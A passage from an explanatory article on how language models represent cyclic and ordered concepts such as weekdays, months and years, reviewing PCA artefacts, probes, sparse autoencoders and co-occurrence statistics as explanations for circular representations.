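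A horseshoe would also pass this test, because the shortest trip round it follows the bend and then jumps across the gap. Telling a ring from a horseshoe requires checking that the gap between the last point and the first is no wider than the others. The weekdays pass this check, because the angles between neighbouring days are all fairly similar.

### What projection leaves out

PCA ranks directions by variance, and the concept of interest may account for little of it. When Gupta and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences giving both a clock time and a day, the first component of the activations at the day's name was almost entirely clock time. The ring of weekdays was in the second and third components. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues found, the ring also came after the intensity direction. In both cases, a plot of only the first two components would have shown the ring edge-on.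 A concept in the fortieth component would not appear in any plot that people normally make.

Averaging avoids this problem but hides how much the individual activations vary. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and viewed the activations in the plane of the ring. The centroids of neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart, while the typical scatter of activations around their own centroid was 0.65 radii. The days therefore overlapped a great deal, which a plot of only the seven centroids would not show.

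To find the source of the scatter, they made six more versions of each excerpt, identical except for the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any effect the preceding text has on all seven days equally. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. So the ring exists in individual sentences, but the context shifts the whole ring, and it's visible only after that shift is subtracted.

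### Waves without a cycle

PCA can also produce curves that look meaningful when the data contain nothing but gradual change. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by a random step each time, with no destination and no tendency to return. They proved that for long walks in very many dimensions, its position along the kth component is a cosine wave:

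position at step t ∝ cos(πkt/n), for a walk of n steps

Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a smooth curve called a Lissajous figure. The first component against the second gives a U-shape, because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1. The second against the third gives a loop with two crossing tails. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

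This happens because in so many dimensions each new step is almost perpendicular to all earlier ones, so the squared distance between two points on the walk depends only on how many steps separate them. PCA picks out the slowest changes first because they account for the most variance, and the slowest smooth changes along a sequence are long waves.

The first two components of the random walk also explain about three quarters of its variance, which many people would take as a sign of simple underlying structure. The kth component explains a share of 6/(π²k²), which is about 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were writing about the path of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any long sequence whose members become steadily less alike. Dyer and Kording were commenting on a 2023 paper by Shinn, which described phantom oscillations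 of this kind in PCA of neuroscience data.

For language models, this makes U-shapes the most suspect. Years, ages and numbers are sequences whose neighbours are used in similar ways, so a U-shaped plot may show only that nearby values have similar activations. A full ring is harder to get by accident. An evenly spaced ring has two components of equal variance, a cosine and a sine with the same period, and its ends meet. The random walk has only one wave at each period, its first component has four times the variance of its second, and its ends stay apart. However, smooth similarity around a cycle does produce a real ring, and the statistics of text may be enough to produce one.

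### Nonsense with the same geometry

High-dimensional space has regularities that are easy to mistake for facts about a model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) argued that categories such as kinds of animal form polytopes (many-dimensional relatives of triangles and pyramids), and that a hierarchy of concepts appears as right angles. For instance, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The paper reported supporting evidence from over 900 concepts in the open models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

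Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the analysis on concepts that should not have shown this geometry. They made five nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects each and found the same right angles and polytopes. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The geometry remained even when they replaced the model's output vectors, which it uses to score each token, with random, untrained ones.

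Part of the explanation is that random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. Golechha and colleagues give the Gemma model's width as 2,048, so the typical deviation is 0.022, or little more than one degree from a right angle. The method also begins with whitening, which rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction. This makes the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

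Once the tokens are perpendicular, the hierarchy follows for any categories. In an example from Golechha and colleagues, the letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". Suppose the three letters have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the vector for "blegg" is their average. Its dot products with the vector for a, which is also the vector for "lant", and with itself are both 1/3, so "blegg" is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant", as with animals and mammals. The polytopes are no more informative, since any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a few dozen points practically always form the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle.

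These measurements would have come out the same whether or not language models have hierarchies. The evidence for the weekday ring holds up better in this comparison, because seven random points in thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart and have no calendar order.

### What a good probe leaves open

GPT-2 has rings for days and months that a probe could read, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday sums that Engels and colleagues gave it, about as many as it would get by guessing.

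Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour moves a weekday's activation slightly round the ring, by up to 6.3 degrees, and that these shifts are regular enough for a probe to detect. But when they moved activations halfway to the next day, the hour that the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a different direction, away from the ring, changed it by one to two hours. So although a probe could read the time of day from the ring, the model was using information from outside it.

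A good linear fit also reveals little about shape. If dates are spread evenly along a half circle, a linear probe for the date accounts for 98.6% of the variation in the date, because the coordinate along the diameter rises nearly in step with the angle. Even for a full circle, the figure is 61%. So a quantity that a linear probe recovers may lie on a line or on a curve that goes mostly in one direction.

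Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, showed that this matters in practice. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to read the release dates of songs, films and books from Llama 2-7b, an older open model from Meta, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents time linearly. Modell confirmed that the year is readable, but also found weighted sums of the coordinates that are high for one decade and low before and after it. If the years lay along a straight line, any weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily with the year, so the years must lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions.

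### Testing a menu of shapes

Since a probe can only fit the shape it is given, one solution is to fit several and compare them. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this that combines probing with MDS. Supervised MDS starts from the labels. Researchers propose a shape by stating how far apart any two labels should be. With the year scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ for the difference between two dates, the choices include:

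line: distance = δ

circle: distance = 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ)

The second formula gives the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. It puts 31 December next to 1 January, while the first puts them as far apart as possible. Classical MDS converts the table of distances into positions, and a regression then finds the linear map that takes the activations closest to those positions. For a circle, the result is essentially a circular probe. The advantage is that one procedure handles lines, half circles, clusters and any other shape with a distance formula, and scores them all the same way.

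The score, known as stress, comes from activations that the regression has not seen:

stress = sum of (distance after projection − ideal distance)² / sum of (ideal distance)²

Stress is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 when every activation is sent to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report the negative logarithm of the stress, so higher scores are better and sending every activation to one point scores 0. Testing on held-out data is essential because the method used at most 500 activations for each task, far fewer than the models' dimensions.

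They tested seven shapes on prompts that described three people doing something at different times and then asked a question, such as who did it first. Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and several months. They acknowledge that this spacing may be partly an artefact, because the durations in the prompts were spaced in roughly the same way. The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who did something in spring, the circle of dates had split into separate clusters for the seasons by the end of the prompt. The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same in models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

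The margins between shapes were often small. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27, a half circle 2.15 and a line 1.85. The half circle has December and January at opposite ends, so the method only just distinguished a closed loop from an open one. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three shapes. Tiblias and colleagues separated them by resampling the data 500 times, which shows that the difference is stable, though still small. They raise the possibility that a model has several valid geometries for one concept and no single best one.

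Their controls with shuffled labels are reassuring in most cases. For durations in the same model, shuffling reduced the score from about 3.0 to 0.5. But for clock times, read at the end of the prompt, the score fell only from 1.21 to 0.99, and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B from 1.04 to 0.98. There was hardly any structure in those cases, but a ranking of seven shapes still puts one first. Another task had only two categories, warm months and cold months, and six of the seven shapes got exactly the same score because nearly any shape can fit two clusters.

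Different shapes also seem to have different baseline scores. With shuffled labels, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on dates, while the logarithmic line scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on durations. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the amount by which a score exceeds its shuffled baseline would be a fairer measure than the raw score. If the true shape is not among the seven candidates, the method can only return the closest one.

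### Learning the shape from the data

Modell's Manifold Probe doesn't need a menu. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year or its cosine. The Manifold Probe learns the target as well, by looking for whichever function f of the year is easiest to read from the activations. It chooses f, the weights and the intercept together to minimise

sum over all examples of (f(year) − w · x − b)² + penalties

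The penalties discourage large weights and jagged functions. f must also have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, which rules out the useless solution in which f and the weights are all zero. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the functions no longer predict anything in test data.

A second step measures how far, and in which direction, the activations move as each function changes. Adding up these movements gives a curve through the activation space. A circular probe with large weights can magnify a tiny variation in the activations into a full-sized circle, but this curve shows the variation at its real size.

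Modell trained the probe on half of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and tested it on the other half. The most readable function was very nearly the year. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the top five functions roughly picked out separate decades, though the probe explained less than half of the variation in each (R² of 0.34 to 0.44). For places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states, which is more structure than a flat map with latitude and longitude.

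It also shows how a circular probe could mislead with real data. If a model even roughly separates the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, the probe can arrange them in a rough heptagon, with the 2010s next to the 1950s.

The Manifold Probe penalises jagged functions, so the smoothness of the curves it finds is partly built in. Its theory also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. This can't be quite true of release dates, since songs from the 1960s and the 2010s differ in much more than their year. Modell estimates that the probe needs tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless PCA first reduces the activations' dimension, which brings back the risk of discarding a concept with little variance.

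### What interventions add

Most of these researchers also intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses the shape. Modell added points from the time curve to Llama 2-7b's activations for the titles of 1,400 works, which made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the chosen date. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20.

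Tiblias and colleagues added random noise instead. Noise in the two or three dimensions found by their method made Llama 3.2 3B worse at answering questions about dates, while the same noise in random subspaces of under 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model depends on those few dimensions. But noise would scramble the date whether it was stored on a circle, a half circle or a line, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for where the model stores dates than for the shape they form.

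A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because a model may use a representation and still give the same answer after researchers damage it. Noise had less effect in later layers, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that by then the model has copied the date to other tokens and can rebuild it from them.

The more basic weakness is that the model may never produce the edited activation by itself. When Engels and colleagues edited the rings in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all prompts, which no real sentence would produce. Modell multiplied the points on the curve by 100 before adding them. We may learn little about how a network normally works from its response to such activations.

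Gupta and colleagues tried to detect the problem by measuring how strongly later layers react to small changes in an activation. Earlier work had found that networks react weakly near naturally occurring activations and strongly elsewhere. On the weekday ring, the reaction was weakest at the seven days, which suggests that the model doesn't normally produce the points between them. The researchers caution that nobody yet knows how reliably this measure identifies natural activations.

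Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by copying a whole activation from one real prompt into another. Engels and colleagues did this for comparison, and in early layers it worked only slightly better than changing the day's position on the ring. But a whole activation contains everything else the model had computed at that token, so a changed answer doesn't show that the ring caused the change. Editing only the ring isolates the shape, but may create an activation that the model has never encountered.

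## Do circles appear in language models, and how common are such shapes?

Circles appear in language models, and Engels and colleagues found some of them without choosing a concept first. Projection and probing can show that the weekdays form a ring, but only after someone thinks to examine weekdays, so we can't use them to learn how many other concepts form shapes. An open-ended search requires a definition of what to look for and a way to pick out candidates from a very crowded activation space.

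### Defining a feature with several dimensions

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that is active on some inputs and gives each of them a position. In symbols, their test for whether a feature breaks up into smaller ones looks for a rotation and shift that splits its coordinates into parts a and b meeting either of these conditions:

separable: p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w × (a distribution in which b is always 0) + (1 − w) × (a distribution that never overlaps with it)

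Any Gaussian cloud is separable, for example, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. A mixture behaves like a lower-dimensional feature for a fixed share w of the time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

Two scores measure how close a feature comes to meeting each condition:

separability index S(f) = the smallest mutual information I(a; b) over all rotations

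mixture index M(f) = the largest possible share of points with |v · f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v · f + c)

Mutual information measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and is zero if they are independent. To calculate the mixture index M, a computer adjusts the direction v and the shift c to find the narrow band that contains the most points, with ε set to 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. On a perfect circle, the fullest band runs along the edge and contains about 22% of the points. Seven points placed exactly at the corners of a heptagon score slightly worse, because a line through two corners contains 2/7 of them, or 29%. Strictly speaking, those seven points are a mixture, so the weekdays can only be irreducible to a degree.

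Both scores depend only on the distribution of activations, not on what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, but it would have required a particular set of prompts, making it unsuitable for an open-ended search.

### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

The search relies on an SAE representing a circle with more than two directions, spread around the circle. Two directions are enough to span the plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, and the SAE's training penalises active directions. With more directions, the SAE can represent each point using only the nearest ones. The directions for one circle should therefore point in similar ways, and grouping similar directions should recover the plane.

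A toy test supported this. An SAE with only two directions, trained on points from a circle, used both directions for every point. An SAE with ten directions spread them around the circle and used a few for each point. The researchers then trained an SAE with 64 directions on two circles in separate planes, and grouping its directions recovered both circles almost exactly.

For language models, the search has three steps.

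1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. Run many activations through the SAE, but rebuild each one from a single group of directions, which removes everything else the activation contained.
3. Project the rebuilt activations and look for shapes, either by eye or with the two scores.

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of those groups. Mistral 7B's sparse autoencoder had 65,536 directions at layer 8, too many for the same clustering method. They instead linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and dropped any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This produced about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected around 2,000.

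### The circles they found

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The researchers had picked these groups by eye, so they checked them against the scores. Ranked by S × (1 − M), days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000. Combining the two scores differently put days 8th and years 12th but months 105th, so the ranking is a rough guide at best.

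Mistral 7B had circles for days and months, with some extra points, such as tokens about the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The calendar order that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B without an SAE also held in Mistral 7B and in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The circles therefore appear in more than one model and with more than one method.

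### Having the circle and doing the sum

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts that a circle would help complete, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day or month and every duration up to a week or a year. The table shows how many each model got right.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
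|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task, so it must have learned the circles for some other reason. The larger models' ability is narrow, since neither could do the same sums in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The two larger models make different mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day early, and of its 19 wrong month answers, 17 were one month early. It also got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, although the answer is the day itself. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, which looks more like falling back on a default. Mistral's one-step errors could come from slightly underestimating an angle, but a model that counted forward and stopped one step early would make the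 same mistakes.

### Moving a day around the circle

The interventions used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each layer, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe on the five largest components of the activations at the day or month token. Then they chose a different day, say Friday, and replaced the activation at "Monday" with

average activation over all prompts + the smallest change that moves the probe's output to Friday's position

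This intervention uses only Friday's place on the circle from a real Friday prompt. If the circle is enough to determine the answer, "Two days from Monday is" should now produce "Sunday". The measure was the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative number means the model now scores the new answer higher. Substituting every other day or month gave 294 weekday experiments and 1,584 month experiments.

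The first of three baselines copied the whole activation from a prompt with the new day, which should be about the best any edit at that token can do. The second copied only the five components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average, which removes the day without supplying a new one.

In early layers, moving the day around the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying the five components, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the circle edit wiped out everything else that varied between prompts, whereas the five-component edit left any other trace of Monday in place. All the edits became less effective around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. After that, changing the original token makes little difference.

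The group also tried positions off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. These experiments show that a position in the plane is enough to steer the answer, but not that the model needs the plane when the rest of the activation is intact, or that it adds angles.

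Fitting a probe can itself create a circle, so the more convincing test used the plane from the open-ended search. The SAE had learned its directions from over a billion tokens of mostly general text, not from the 49 weekday questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, where the researchers had found this plane, editing within it gave an average score of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe. At layer 6, without refitting, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the fitted probe scored 0.029, practically no effect. The fitted probe had probably picked up details of one layer, while the SAE had found a plane that neighbouring layers share. The test covered only one model and a few layers, but it is good evidence that the weekday plane exists independently of the probe.

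The answer forms a circle too, but an ordinary projection doesn't show it because the starting day and the duration account for most of the variation at the final token. Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that either could explain separately, and in layer 25 of Mistral the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They took this as a sign that the model might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

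### What superposition leaves unexplained

Superposition explains why a model's directions overlap, but not why Monday is next to Tuesday. Suppose we described an activation space by listing every feature and when it is active, and added only that the directions are nearly perpendicular and otherwise arbitrary. A space with the weekdays in random order could fit this description, but any later layer that depended on calendar order would fail in it. The description therefore leaves out something important. Listing the exact directions would restore the order without explaining it, just as copying a model's weights would reproduce the model without explaining how it works.

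The overlaps between all pairs of feature directions determine their whole arrangement, apart from a rotation. Adding these overlaps to the description, on the grounds that related features overlap more than unrelated ones, therefore amounts to supplying the structure that needed an explanation. The calendar circles are also fairly strong evidence against a stricter version of superposition, which holds that only the total interference with a feature matters, and not which other features cause it.

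It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond days and months. Researchers already knew that toy networks represent numbers as points on circles, so they were ready to notice circles in language models and might have overlooked less familiar shapes. Days and months may also be unusually favourable cases, because a circle is the obvious arrangement for anything that repeats.

### Two very different impressions

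Apart from days and months, Engels and colleagues saw nothing obviously interesting and clearly irreducible in the roughly 2,000 Mistral groups they inspected. They weren't sure why. They might have failed to interpret some shapes, the shapes might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak, or there might not be many such shapes. They plotted two components at a time, and a complicated shape can easily look like a blob in two dimensions.

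Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, concluded nearly the opposite, calling manifolds ubiquitous. They chose nine concepts, wrote or collected texts in which each one varied, and ran PCA on the final-token activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "They are 40 years old" gave one point for age.

| Concept | Shape | Number of texts |
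|---|---|---|
| Days | Circle | 420 |
| Years | Helix | 199 |
| Colours | Paraboloid (a bowl) | About 900 |
| Places | Branching tree | About 4,000 |
| Temperature | Line | 150 |
| Age | Line | 99 |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 |
| Political bias | One-dimensional | Varied |

More than half of these are lines, though they may bend through several dimensions, and only one is a circle. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary by degrees, so the list shows that such concepts tend to have orderly representations, but not that most of a model's features do. The plots alone are weak evidence for the exact shapes, because PCA turns almost any gradual change into a smooth curve. However, the researchers also steered the model between the average representations for different values, and the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly.

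Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. The earlier search excluded lines by definition because they are one-dimensional, but several of its GPT-2 groups arranged numbers or amounts of money by size and would have qualified for the table. The samples also differ, since plotting a concept that varies by degrees usually reveals some order, while plotting a random group of SAE directions usually doesn't.

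### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up a shape

The search method probably explains another part of the disagreement, because it can find only shapes whose pieces end up in the same group. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE could represent a shape such as the weekday ring.

- In capture, a small fixed set of directions spans the plane. The same directions are active for every day, and only their strengths change.
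- In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch of the ring. One is active for Monday, another for Tuesday, and they rarely overlap.
- In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, so several are active for each day and no small set accounts for the ring.

The first test used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, placed in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of positions on four of the shapes. SAEs with 512 directions shattered the shapes when very few directions could be active at once and diluted them when many could. They captured the shapes best with about four active directions per point. Fully spanning four of these shapes would take about ten directions on average, so even the best setting can't have captured everything.

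For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. To test for capture, they selected the most useful directions for a concept one at a time and measured how much of the variation the selected set could rebuild:

restricted R² = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt points) / (total variation of the true points)

In a captured circle, this would level off after two directions. In the real SAEs, it kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupied, which indicates dilution. For example, some directions for years were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a decade. Neither kind would look like part of a helix on its own.

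Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs divided the same shape into very different directions, but that the arrangement of points within the shape was very similar across SAEs. This suggests that the arrangement comes from the language model, while the way it is divided depends on the SAE.

### Putting the pieces back together

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to which SAE directions belong together if the SAE has captured a shape, because directions that span a plane efficiently may be perpendicular. It can also fail when the SAE has split the shape into separate directions. If n directions are evenly spaced around a flat circle, the cosine between neighbours is cos(360°/n). For seven directions, one for each day of the week, this is 0.62, which is above the cutoff of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral. For five directions it is 0.31, and for four, such as one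 for each season, it is 0. Their search would have put the directions in these two smaller sets into separate groups and never plotted the circle, unless the directions also had something else in common, such as an intensity component.

Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which directions are active together. Their preferred method borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each direction i has a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the model assigns each pattern of activity a probability:

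p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + sum over directions of hᵢ sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together, negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, and zero if they are unrelated after accounting for all the other directions. A strong coupling of either sign can indicate that two directions belong to the same shape. Negative couplings matter because the "Monday" and "Tuesday" directions in a shattered ring are almost never active for the same token.

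This may explain why, in the earlier search, the group got less interesting results from grouping directions by how often they were active together than from grouping them by cosine similarity. A measure of overlap scores a pair of mutually exclusive directions as zero, the same as an unrelated pair, so it would miss a shattered ring.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity using the three best directions for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperature). Ising couplings and the probability that one direction is active given another separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. Nine directions chosen with the help of labels aren't enough to show that a method works on a whole dictionary. Applied to a full SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, along with a shape nobody had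 been looking for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still described this kind of recovery as unreliable and called it a workaround.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used correlations and Ising-style couplings to try to recover shapes from SAEs trained on image models, but reported little success.

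### Searching for whole shapes

Alternatively, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tries to avoid breaking the shapes up. It replaces the single directions of an SAE with small blocks of directions, and penalises the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. A whole colour circle can then activate as one unit.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested this on artificial data with 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes. The best-matching single direction of an ordinary SAE recovered shapes with an average R² of 0.36, and grouping the SAE's directions afterwards raised this to between 0.60 and 0.65. Blocks scored 0.77. When some shapes tended to occur together, as concepts do in real data, the grouping methods dropped to between 0.41 and 0.59, while blocks stayed at 0.77. This is a serious problem for any method based on co-occurrence, which can mistake two concepts that often appear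 together for one shape. But some shapes were still split, usually between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the unit in another way. An ordinary SAE direction responds to a weighted sum of coordinates. Theirs can respond to a weighted sum of squares:

response = λ₁ (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ (v₂ · x)² + …

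If v₁ and v₂ span the plane of a ring and have equal weights, the response is proportional to cos² θ + sin² θ, which is 1 at every angle. A single unit can therefore respond equally to all seven days of the week, and v₁ and v₂ give the plane in which to view them.

With this method, Dooms and colleagues report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models. Their hand-picked examples from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 include a unit for years and another for words connected with the United States. They also point out that an autoencoder with a built-in geometry tends to find that geometry instead of the data's own. The same caution applies to their method, which may make shapes seem common because its units can combine several directions from the start, just as an SAE designed to find single directions will make them seem rare.

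## Do circles come from computation or from the statistics of text?

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a network can form a circle without using it to calculate. The other likely source is the training text. If "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July", and the same pattern holds for the rest of the year, that might be enough to arrange the months in a circle.

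Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out when this happens. They started with word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and much simpler than transformers. Each is a table with one fixed vector for each word. It learns only from how often pairs of words appear close together, and it has no layers to compute anything from the vectors.

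### From word counts to waves

Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window of text. If two words are unrelated, P(i, j) equals P(i) × P(j). The association between them is the difference from this value, divided by an average:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

M is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict, and always between −2 and 2. Training a word embedding model roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce M as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

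The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by M scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same association as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the month table is then the row above it moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, write c(d) for the association between months d apart, and multiply the row for month j by a cosine wave with k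 cycles per year:

sum over d of c(d) cos(2πk(j + d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πkj/12)

where λₖ = sum over d of c(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine terms cancel because the association is the same d months forward as d months back. The wave comes out with its pattern unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The same calculation gives the same eigenvalue for the sine wave. Each frequency except the fastest, which has no separate sine, therefore gives a cosine and a sine of equal size, and these are the coordinates of a circle.

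### Four seasons by hand

The case of the four seasons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

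There are four eigenvectors. To get the eigenvalue of each, multiply it by the row of a season where its own entry is 1 (the summer row for (0, 1, 0, −1), and the spring row for the rest):

- (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2
- (1, 0, −1, 0) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 0.8
- (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2

The first gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average, as PCA does, removes it. The next two are the cosine and sine of a wave with one cycle per year. After scaling, they put spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). The seasons are on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only associations between pairs.

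The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate, which is 0.22 for spring and autumn and −0.22 for summer and winter. The circle therefore bends up at two opposite points and down at the other two, like a saddle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had seen this bending in Mistral 7B, where the rings for days and months look flat in two components but rise and fall in the third. Karkada and colleagues attribute the months' saddle to the wave with two cycles per year.

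Symmetry guarantees that the components are waves, but not that the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. If you swap 0.5 and 0.2 in the table, so that opposite seasons are more strongly associated than neighbours, the alternating pattern has the largest eigenvalue after centring (1.1, against 0.5 for the other two). A plot of the leading component would then put spring with autumn. The months form a ring in calendar order because their association weakens as they get further apart in the year. In Wikipedia it weakens roughly exponentially, so each faster wave has a smaller eigenvalue than the one before.

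### Years, maps and the success of linear probes

Years don't wrap round, so their table isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem exactly for associations that fade exponentially. The eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles, so the ends of the curve don't meet. The slowest components give an open loop, and the faster ones add ripples. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous figure.

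These curves are closely related to those that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived for random walks. If the association fades over a span much longer than the sequence, the squared distance between two years grows in proportion to the gap between them, as it does in a random walk, and the formulas become the same.

Places on a map are unevenly spaced, so there is no neat formula for the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two US states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied gradually across the country, and so did the leading components of real word embeddings.

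The waves also explain why linear probes so often succeed in reading dates and locations. Any smooth pattern can be approximated by adding up waves, and a linear probe adds up components. If a probe uses the r largest components, its squared error, as a share of the total variation, shrinks at least as fast as

error² ~ r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for a timeline or a cycle and 2 for a map. For a cycle with many points, one cosine and sine pair leaves 39% of the variation unexplained, and five pairs leave 11%. Progress is slower for a map, where halving this bound takes about four times as many components.

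Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 of the years. The training error fell roughly as predicted while the probe used few components. At 60 components, one for each training year, the probe fitted those years perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. The same overfitting lets a probe put seven centroids on any circle.

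### Tests on Wikipedia and in a language model

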